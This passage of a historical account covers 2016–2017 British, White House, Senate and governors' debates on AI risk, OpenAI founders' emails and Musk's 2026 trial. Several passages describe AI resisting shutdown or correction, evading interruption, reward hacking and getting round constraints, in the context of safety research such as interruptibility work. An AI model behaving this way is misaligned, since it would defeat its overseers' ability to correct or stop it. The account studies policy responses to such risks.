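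He later sent the committee a note in his own name, recommending a "community of interest" that would include AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries. The Oxford Martin School's list of FHI's proposals includes a standing body with the same mix of members, so he seems to have been keener on a permanent forum in writing than in his oral evidence.

### What the committee kept

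The committee published its report on 12 October 2016. It used Cotton-Barratt's evidence in six places, but little of the evidence it used concerned the subject he had come to discuss.

| Subject | What he told the committee | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People cannot yet see how learning systems reach decisions, and should develop ways to | Yes, twice |
| Health data | AI could improve care, but it extracts more information from the same records | Yes |
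| British leadership | Britain leads the world in research on AI's long-term effects | Yes, without "long-term" |
| Whom to involve | Researchers, ethicists, social scientists, industry and ministries | Yes |
| Urgency | Powerful general AI deserves attention now, even if it is decades away | In a footnote, about AI in general |
| Timing | Even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2050, and 10% in the 2020s | No |
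| Lasting rules | Today's rules should still work for much more capable systems | No |
| Human involvement | Machines should consult people on important plans | No |
| Value alignment | It may prove hard, and the government should not assume otherwise | No |
| Early research | The stakes justify working on safety before the technology exists | No |

The entries on leadership and urgency both come from one answer. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, Cotton-Barratt was discussing "more general and powerful artificial intelligence". He said that it deserved attention even if it was some decades off, and that a small research community, led by Britain, was "looking into these questions". The committee cited the first part to show that the legal and ethical issues of AI needed attention now, just after giving driverless cars and cancer diagnosis as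 examples. It quoted the second part to show that Britain was well placed to develop good governance of robotics and AI. The words are accurate, but a reader would not guess from them that FHI and CSER were founded to address a different concern.

The committee made less use of Price's submission, which was about preparing for general AI. It cited the submission once, in a footnote, to support the statement that nobody had built general AI yet. The longest passages the committee quoted from the network were about health records and jobs. The one on jobs came from the Global Priorities Project, which suggested that work "we cannot yet imagine" might replace the jobs automation destroyed.

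The committee briefly addressed the long-term argument in its introduction, noting a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was even possible. It quoted the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The MPs then turned to robots and did not mention general AI in any of their conclusions.

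Under the heading "Safety and Control", the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also covered some of the technical work on control. It described a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with academics at Oxford to let people interrupt an AI repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The work addressed a small, practical version of Bostrom's worry that a system with a goal has a reason not to be switched off, and Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong was one of its two authors. The committee also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Both papers came out in June 2016, after Cotton-Barratt had given evidence. Three of the MPs visited DeepMind that month and put questions to its founders, and the discussion covered safety. The MPs evidently found the problem easier to write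 about as engineering work than as a forecast of catastrophe.

Some of the omissions have ordinary explanations. The inquiry was mostly about jobs, funding and skills, and only one of its 12 witnesses had come to talk about the long term. Blackwood left the chair in July. Only five members, not including Stringer or Dowd, attended the September meeting that approved the report. Cotton-Barratt's caution probably mattered more, because a committee looks for things to recommend and he had told this one not to settle the long-term questions.

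The MPs did conclude that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", which fits his advice. But Buckingham and the trade association techUK had also warned them against regulating too early, because they feared it would stifle innovation. The committee quoted both of them on this point and did not quote him.

### The proposed commission and the government's reply

The main recommendation on ethics was to set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would draw up principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and organise a public dialogue. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, charities and the public.

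The joint submission from FHI and its allies probably contributed to the MPs' recommendation, but it was one of several making similar proposals. The committee mentioned their Warnock-style commission just before a rival proposal from the innovation foundation Nesta, which wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The MPs wanted a permanent body, whereas Warnock's inquiry had disbanded after reporting. Their recommendation was therefore closer to Nesta's idea and to Price's, though they did not credit Price with it.

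The proposed remit covered "recent and potential developments in AI", and the commission would advise on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". On a generous reading, this would have let the commission consider slowing down dangerous research, as Bostrom had suggested. But the remit lacked the explicit long-term focus that Price had considered essential. The committee also wanted the commission to work closely with the new Council of Data Ethics, whose concerns were privacy and consent.

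In the committee's press notice for the launch, published by Wired-Gov as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, interim chair Tania Mathias said that government leadership in robotics and AI "has been lacking". The Royal Society (2016) responded the same day by pointing to a review of data governance that it was already conducting with the British Academy, and said it hoped the government would find the review useful.

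On 21 October, nine days after the report came out, the Alan Turing Institute (2016) wrote to the committee about the proposed commission. The committee published the letter on 3 November, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the official list of the inquiry's documents. The government's reply, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *5th Special Report* (2017), followed on 16 January 2017, about a month after the usual deadline.

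Ministers had shown little interest in creating a new body during the inquiry. In their first submission, they left the discussion of AI's effects to lawyers, computer scientists, the national academies and regulators, and did not mention a role for the government. When the committee asked about this, ministers accepted that they had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". They said they would keep working with the academies, the Government Office for Science and the Turing Institute on ethics and governance.

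The Royal Society (2017) reported the next day that Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired the academies' data governance project, had welcomed the reply as a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and soundest regulation. The government never created a commission at the Turing Institute, and the MPs had little time to pursue the matter. Their inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. A Lords committee began a broader inquiry that summer.

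In November 2017 the government announced a similar body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to advise it on AI and data. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) traced the centre partly to the academies' recommendation on data governance, as did the British Academy's *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world*, which put the centre's budget at £9 million. Both organisations had reasons to claim some credit, since the British Academy had co-written the recommendation and Nuffield had supported it. Still, their account fits the centre's name and the government's stated purpose of laying the foundations for businesses and public services to adopt AI.

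## The White House consultation and the first Senate hearing on AI, 2016

On 27 June 2016, about a month after Cotton-Barratt gave evidence in London, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the American public for its views on AI. In May, OSTP had announced a series of workshops and a new subcommittee to coordinate federal work on the subject. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was open to anyone until 22 July, with responses limited to 2,000 words. The third of the request's eleven topics was "the safety and control issues for AI", which invited comment from people worried about superintelligence more directly than the MPs had.

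In June 2016, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted a White House workshop on AI safety. According to an attendee's *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, the workshop was the idea of Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and dealt with near-term safety and reliability.

OSTP received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016) released on 6 September. At least six came from the network of researchers described earlier: two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and one each from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI and Huw Price. OSTP had no duty to reply to them, but the government's report that October addressed their concern.

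### The submissions

MIRI gave the fullest explanation of the danger. Nate Soares, writing on its behalf, quoted Russell's argument about a machine with a slightly wrong objective. Like Russell, he dismissed the idea of machines becoming conscious and rebelling, and said the worry was that they would pursue their programmed goals "all too well". He compared this to writing a tax code, where people may follow the rules to the letter and still produce a result that lawmakers didn't want. Writing such rules is hard even when lawmakers can count on some goodwill and common sense. An advanced AI might have neither, and would act much faster than people do.

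Soares proposed three kinds of research. The first would help designers specify the right goals, for example by building systems that learn what people want by watching them. The second would help make sure a system reliably pursues its goals. The third would make mistakes survivable, for example by designing a system that lets people shut it down and has no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

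His colleague Andrew Critch wrote in a separate response that nobody should approach superintelligent machines by building things to see what happens, although machine learning had advanced quickly that way. He thought AI researchers should learn from computer security, where companies spend much of their research time trying to break into their own systems.

Bostrom, writing for FHI, offered four topics that he called "shovel ready", a term for building projects that can start as soon as the money arrives. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a selection of the responses, includes them:

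- Scalable oversight: getting a system to behave as its makers intend even when they can rarely check its work.
- Interruptibility: extending FHI's work with DeepMind on a "kill switch", so that people can halt even a very capable system in an emergency.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from taking its objective too literally, for example by causing problems in order to earn a reward for solving them.
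- Value learning: working out what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational.

Brundage had complained the year before that Bostrom's book contained few concrete suggestions. These four suggestions were concrete, and a funding agency could pay for all of them without taking a view on whether superintelligence was coming.

The other allies also asked mainly for research. Anthony Aguirre of FLI argued that any formal statement of human values will leave out important things, because people take them for granted and don't reliably remember to mention them. He expected companies to keep funding profitable research and thought the public should fund more work on safety. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that, over the very long term, AI systems would need to understand and be aligned with their users' values. He said public money could help researchers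 start on this early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Price sent the White House the same story about Good's "mega-Keynes" that he had told the MPs.

MIRI advised against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI could do so much good in the meantime. Soares was more concerned about haste, writing that scientists and engineers would have more reason to cut corners on safety if they feared losing a race. He wanted governments to eventually offer incentives for companies and countries to develop advanced AI together.

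Other respondents wanted the White House to dismiss the fears. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that worries about rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, an assumption Soares had rejected in his own response. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belong in science fiction and school debating clubs, though he approvingly quoted FLI on the value of safety research. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, urged officials to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

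Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. He thought people had mistaken success at narrow tasks, such as that of DeepMind's Go program, for general intelligence. He also said that losing control of an AI was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a superintelligence would try to prevent its operators from correcting it, which a faulty autopilot does not do.

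Although he was a sceptic, Smith also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He was more open to regulation than MIRI on one point, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could keep up.

Sven Koenig, who wrote for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He thought exaggerated optimism and pessimism were both harmful, and feared that people who expected too much of AI would be disappointed and turn against research on it. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote one of the gloomiest responses in MIRI's selection. He said that an AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and that researchers would need training data to teach it to like humanity.

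### The White House's answer

On 12 October 2016, the same day the MPs published their report, OSTP released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

The officials described the danger more starkly than MIRI's main submission had, which did not mention extinction. In the passages that MIRI reprinted, they explained the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far ahead of people. If people could no longer understand or control such machines, they might lose control of their destiny at best and be "extinct at worst". But the officials called this a "dystopian vision" and attributed it to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders". In that passage, the officials did not mention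 the academics who had just written to them or explain how a badly chosen goal could lead to such an outcome.

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The report recommended addressing the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

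The officials sounded too sure about the timing. Their report also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. "Decades" fairly summarized the middle of the forecasts, but "at least decades" left out the chance that human-level AI would come sooner.

Their argument about policy was better. The people most worried about superintelligence had mostly asked for research, and MIRI had told the government not to regulate broadly. But the argument does not hold for international competition. A government that expects powerful AI to be controllable has good reason to try to build it first, while one that fears losing control has a reason to slow the race down, as Soares had pointed out.

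The officials also considered how a government might notice that general AI was approaching. Researchers had told them to look for systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others suggested watching for a single method that replaced several separate ones, or for "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned on one problem to a new one. Large language models have since shown the last two signs to a large degree. The officials thought forecasting tournaments and repeated surveys of experts could help.

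President Obama also relied on advance warning when *Wired* asked him about Bostrom's book that autumn. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, but he saw "some prudence" in setting benchmarks that would show it coming. If people had three or five decades of notice, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". This assumes that the warning will come early enough and that somebody will act on it.

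MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized it in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard 2016). The officials had written that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

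### The Cruz hearing

On 30 November, seven weeks after the White House report, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) mentioned the report and its 23 recommendations. By then, Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and the administration that made the recommendations had less than two months left in office.

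Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. His office described the subcommittee's hearing as the first in Congress to focus "solely" on AI (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). The word "solely" matters because Congress's Joint Economic Committee, of which Cruz was also a member, had held a hearing in May on a closely related subject, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016).

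Cruz invited five witnesses:

- Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI.
- Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory and was interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new industry-backed body.
- Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google vice president.
- Steve Chien, who worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.
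- Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at a cancer centre in Texas.

Only the first four appeared, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. None of them came from MIRI, FHI or FLI, so Brockman was probably the witness most likely to explain the case for worrying about superintelligence.

Cruz's opening remarks were mostly about economic growth and foreign competition. He warned that letting China, Russia or others take the lead would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and might endanger its security. Near the end, he mentioned "potential threats" from AI but did not say what they were.

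### Brockman's statement

*Statement of Greg Brockman* names OpenAI's chairs, Altman and Musk, but does not mention Musk's public warnings about AI. Brockman told the senators that the United States had a lead in AI but "hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had won the top categories in an image recognition contest that year, and South Korea had announced a billion-dollar fund. He then made three recommendations.

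The first was to compete on applications but cooperate on basic research. Brockman said that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover" in basic research, because this attracted good scientists and let companies build on each other's work, while the laboratories kept the details of their products private. DeepMind, for example, had published the methods it used to master Atari games, but not how it applied such methods to make Google's data centres more efficient. Brockman thought this openness had drawn the world's researchers to America. He wanted the government to spend more than the $1.1 billion it had put into unclassified AI work in 2015, and to help universities train more people and pay them better.

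Openness has a drawback if the technology is dangerous, because it also helps careless or malicious developers. Brockman did not raise this in his statement. OpenAI later stopped publishing the technical details of its most capable models.

His second recommendation was public measurement and contests. Advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades", he wrote, so officials needed data to tell progress from hype. Contests also gave researchers a target. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for self-driving cars over 150 miles of desert, and the best car covered seven. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course that imitated city streets. The ImageNet contest in image recognition began in 2010 with a task beyond any existing system. Two years later a neural network won it and set off the current boom. Ilya Sutskever, one of the network's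 creators, later co-founded OpenAI.

Brockman made his one important forecast in this part of the statement: "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." The general systems he described would have several abilities and could do many tasks and "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble", but they would fall short of human-level AI. They would need new tests, because fixed datasets could not show how a system would behave once its actions changed its surroundings. He wanted the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress.

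Improvisation worried Critch, who had warned OSTP that a powerful system might find "clever" ways around the constraints people put on it. Brockman presented improvisation to the senators only as something to measure. His proposal for monitoring would still have been useful to a government that shared Critch's concern, and it was more specific than anything Cotton-Barratt had offered the MPs on tracking progress.

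Brockman's third recommendation was that industry and government should coordinate early on safety, security and ethics. The internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, he said, and companies such as Target were still being hacked as a result. He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which OpenAI had helped to write and the MPs had also cited, as a "roadmap" for research. The paper covers practical problems of the kind Bostrom had listed for the White House, and others such as how to stop a robot from damaging its surroundings while it pursues its goal. In one example, a cleaning robot gets its reward by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Brockman did not describe any of these problems. For this recommendation, he asked only that the White House's AI subcommittee meet companies regularly and tell them what it needed to know about progress.

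Brockman did not mention superintelligence or extinction in his statement, or explain that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal. Goodfellow had said more about the long-term problem when he wrote to OSTP for the same organisation four months earlier. Brockman ended with a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035. He wrote that the most powerful economy would eventually need to be the most AI-driven one, so the United States "must lead". This argument suited a subcommittee concerned with competitiveness, but it also encouraged the kind of race that Soares had warned about. Brockman returned to Congress in 2018.

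### Skynet and the demon

Cruz asked the witnesses about losing control of AI. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, reported that he said, "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", referring to the computer in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Musk was right to fear that people were "summoning the demon", a line Nicola Blackwood had quoted to open the Commons inquiry in May.

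Horvitz blamed Hollywood for much of the hype and said nothing like Skynet was possible with existing technology. But he told Cruz it was worth working now on basic questions, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. CRA reports that he also saw value in imagining bad outcomes to prevent them.

He had treated the problem more seriously in writing. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed several ways an AI might cause unintended harm, such as when attackers tampered with it or it met a situation its designers had not considered. He added that some people feared smart systems might modify "their own operating parameters and machinery". He called these concerns directions for research and suggested possible approaches, including mathematical proofs that a system will stay within limits, continuous monitoring, and fail-safe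 designs from other fields of engineering. He also wrote that as systems gained more autonomy, the values guiding their decisions would need to match those of people and society.

This was closer to the research that MIRI and FHI wanted than anything in Brockman's statement. Horvitz cited *Concrete Problems* too, and had spoken at the White House's safety workshop in June. But he illustrated the point about values with a self-driving car weighing passengers' safety against pedestrians', not with a machine that resists correction. None of his six recommendations was specifically about safety research.

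Moore told the senators that AI systems were like "idiot savants" that could only "search the space we prescribe really well", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). This was a reasonable answer about the systems of 2016, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because Russell was worried about machines that search very well for ways to meet a badly chosen objective.

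*Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (Moore, 2016) does not mention AI escaping human control. Moore expected deep learning to make general AI possible, by which he meant a platform for many complex tasks. He thought such systems might always have limitations and would therefore work alongside people. Like Jennings in London, he conceded that traditional methods of checking software did not fully work on systems that keep learning. He supported the White House's call for a "science of safety, dependability, and trust". He also listed "provable AI safety" among the advances that North American professors had already made, although MIRI considered the problem unsolved.

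Brockman told the hearing that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". The early end of that range, 2026, was well before the White House's "at least decades". The accounts of the hearing do not record any senator asking about the difference. He thought it more important to work on questions that people could answer now, which would help with later ones such as job losses. He said the biggest risk was that researchers would lose their openness.

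CRA reports that the witnesses agreed there was no imminent threat but that people should start thinking about the dangers now. The senators heard far more about money and training. Moore said the "talent war" kept him awake at night, and he wanted to prepare a million high school students for the industry. *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016), Carnegie Mellon's own report of the day, opens with that figure. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how America could win the talent war.

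Reporters drew much the same conclusion. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) dismissed Cruz's "limp Skynet joke" and treated hacking as the more pressing danger. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* led with Cruz's fear that America could lose its lead, and The Register opened with how the country could stay ahead. Gizmodo had mocked the hearing the day before, joking that Cruz wanted a farm full of robots so that he could kill them.

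Inverse's coverage focused on jobs. Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, had also cited Musk, but on jobs rather than on "summoning the demon." He was worried about Musk's prediction that robots would take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living.

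## Elon Musk's warning to US governors in 2017 and what the states did

MPs and senators had quoted Elon Musk's line about "summoning the demon" without hearing from him. On 15 July 2017 he warned American officials about AI in person, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, had invited him and interviewed him on stage, and other governors asked questions. Musk did not testify under oath, and the governors had no duty to respond.

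### The warning

AI came up when Sandoval asked, with a grin, whether robots would take everyone's jobs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. Musk thought robots would eventually do everything better than people, and admitted he wasn't sure what to do about it. He also called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript of his remarks on AI.

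Musk wanted governments to regulate AI before it did serious harm. He said that normally a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and years later the government sets up an agency over the industry's objections. He thought this was tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, which could harm some people but did not endanger society as a whole. He said that if governments waited this long to regulate AI, they would be too late.

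He also argued that companies could not slow down on their own. If a company's competitors were building AI and it wasn't, he said, "they will crush you", so it had to build AI too, and its shareholders would ask why it wasn't going faster. He said only a regulator could tell every company to pause until the regulator was convinced that their systems were safe. Nate Soares of MIRI had also warned of a race but had advised against broad regulation.

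Musk said that people would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", a line many news reports quoted. But he thought the most dangerous thing was "deep intelligence in the network", GeekWire reported. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) recounts his examples of how such a system might start a war with fake news and spoofed emails, perhaps to profit from bets on defence stocks.

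Musk had used the stock-market example the year before, in a documentary by Werner Herzog. According to Fortune (2016), he said in the film that the biggest risk was that an AI would follow the goal people gave it, not that it would develop a will of its own. An AI told only to maximise the value of a portfolio might buy defence stocks, bet against consumer stocks and start a war. This is a good example of Russell's argument about a machine with a slightly wrong objective, because nobody in it has to want a war. But it is a thought experiment, not evidence that such a system was close.

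### The governors' doubts

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk that he had spent his career trying to reduce regulation. Ducey was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know what we are dealing with", according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. He wasn't sure what policymakers could do except push for slower development. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also pressed Musk for specifics.

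Musk replied that a new agency should first gain insight into AI and then make rules. He said that the government didn't have that insight yet, and that once people knew what was happening they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". He expected most AI companies, but not his own, to "squawk" about regulation.

This answers part of Ducey's objection, because an agency can study a technology before it knows what to forbid. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already told the Senate how officials might measure progress. But an agency that only studied AI could not order the pause that Musk's argument about racing called for. In the published accounts, Musk seemed sure of what the agency would find, but he did not say what it would have to find before it started making rules, or how a company could show that its system was safe.

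Hickenlooper, at least, was impressed. He said afterwards that you could have heard a pin drop.

### The evidence and the comparison with other industries

Musk mostly asked the governors to trust him. He said he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI" and described systems that had learned to play video games and to walk, according to The Nevada Independent. These examples showed that machines were learning new skills quickly, but not that a machine would resist control or how soon one might be able to.

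Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI revealed some of what he had been hearing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court record and from OpenAI's own posts. On 12 July 2017, three days before the governors' meeting, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote to him about how fast hardware was improving. Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, which implied that AGI might arrive between about 2023 and 2025.

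The governors might have found that forecast more useful than Musk's general alarm, because they could have asked other experts about it. They would also have heard reasons to doubt it, since Sutskever's email listed several "key ideas" the field still lacked, such as how to build a system that copes with situations it was not trained for. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.

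Musk's comparison of AI with other industries explains the incentives well. He said that even very libertarian people want somebody to check that aircraft manufacturers aren't cutting corners because profits were down that quarter. An AI company racing its competitors is similarly tempted to cut corners.

The comparison is less helpful on what the regulator would do. Aviation officials can study crashes, and drug regulators can demand clinical trials. In 2017 nobody had an equivalent test for whether a highly capable AI would stay under control. Nick Jennings had conceded the same to MPs about systems that keep learning. Drug regulation does offer a precedent for checking safety in advance, because American law has required such checks before a new drug goes on sale since 1938. But Congress passed that law only after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and Musk wanted to avoid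 waiting for deaths before regulating.

Musk was also talking to the wrong level of government. The American regulators he named, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, are federal. Musk argued that all the companies building AI had to pause together, but a governor could not stop a company in another state.

### Musk's interests

Musk also discussed Tesla's business with governors that weekend. Several states barred carmakers from selling directly to customers, which was how Tesla sold its cars. Tesla asked for a private meeting with Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who suggested that Musk negotiate a compromise with the state's car dealers, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. Direct sales also came up in Musk's private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut. Musk was asking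 governors for favours as a businessman while advising them as an expert, although opposing rules that protect car dealers is consistent with supporting rules on AI safety.

Musk also had a stake in AI. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that he gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. On 13 July, two days before Musk addressed the governors, Brockman described a conversation about OpenAI's future in which the other person, apparently Musk, had said that a non-profit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. By September Musk was proposing a company of which he would "unequivocally have initial control". Sutskever and Brockman objected that this structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and the talks collapsed.

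While Musk was warning the governors about companies that had to race, he was planning to turn his own laboratory, OpenAI, into such a company. In his account of the race, a worried person would do this if no regulator stepped in. But a pause for everyone would also have helped a laboratory that was behind, and Musk thought OpenAI was. In January 2018 he told colleagues that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

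His fear was probably sincere. He had made the remark about the demon in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and in February 2016 he wrote privately that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He described AI itself as the danger when he spoke to the governors, but in emails to his colleagues he worried more about who would build it first, and complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

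### Zuckerberg and the researchers

Some AI researchers thought Musk was worrying about the wrong thing. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected several replies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, called the remarks alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating the much less capable AI that already existed. In an interview that week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested regulating self-driving Teslas and asked which behaviour Musk wanted a regulator to change. The governors had been asking the same question, and Musk still had no detailed answer.

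Later that month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "pretty irresponsible" to talk up doomsday scenarios. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Musk and Zuckerberg had been having this argument for at least a year. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist asked Musk's office to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Zuckerberg had said that machines would always be subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. Musk answered that any powerful technology can do both good and harm, and that no single company or person should control AI. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote.

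Zuckerberg's exception covers most of what worried Bostrom and Russell, because they think people could easily make mistakes without noticing in time. In 2016 Musk wanted to distribute AI's power widely, but in 2017 he wanted a regulator that could halt everyone, which would concentrate considerable power in the regulator.

By early August, Musk sounded more moderate. Fortune (2017) reported that he distinguished insight from oversight and said he did not want to stop AI development. This made his proposal easier to accept, but it also weakened the pause he had described to the governors.

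### What OpenAI's founders wrote about government

The emails show that OpenAI's founders planned from the beginning to support regulation. When Sam Altman first suggested the laboratory to Musk, on 25 May 2015, he wrote that they would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he discussed a "regulation letter" they had evidently been planning. Altman wanted to publish the letter once the laboratory was under way, saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

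Altman thought more people would support the letter if he waited, which is a reasonable tactical judgment. Waiting also meant that the founders put off asking for constraints on AI until they had started building it. None of the later emails in the collection mentions the letter.

OpenAI's founders were also less committed to openness than Brockman's Senate testimony suggested. In January 2016, well before that hearing, Sutskever wrote to Brockman, Musk and Altman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." The founders did not keep this view entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply for *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Still, the emails would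 have been useful for senators to know about when deciding how much to rely on companies publishing their work.

OpenAI's founders expected governments to become much more involved. On 21 July 2017, six days after the governors' meeting, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and warned that Beijing would "do whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI to remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and eventually become a "Government project (when: ??)". He did not explain what this would involve, but such a project would go well beyond the monitoring he had proposed to the Senate and the agency Musk had just described to the governors.

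On 31 January 2018, Brockman discussed advising officials in a long email about how OpenAI could compete with Google. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that one way to keep it was to give the government "trusted, unbiased policy advice". He had often heard that officials mistrusted advice from certain companies, whose names are blacked out in the published version. He also called for more work on safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Brockman saw good advice as a competitive advantage as well as a public service, but the email does not show that OpenAI's advice was dishonest.

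That April, Altman sent Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in February, a draft of its charter. In it, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." The promise was a voluntary version of what he had wanted regulators to impose, though OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

### Musk's account in court

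Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that Musk had lobbied governments for rules on AGI before he helped found OpenAI, but that "the government was not stepping up", according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*.

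Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI" (*Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Axios, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reports that Savitt also asked about press coverage and White House statements. The main evidence for the warning is therefore Musk's own account. If he did warn Obama, it had little visible effect on what Obama told *Wired* about AI the following year.

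Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation on Twitter, now X. Musk couldn't remember. He had done so in August 2024, for example, when he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill.

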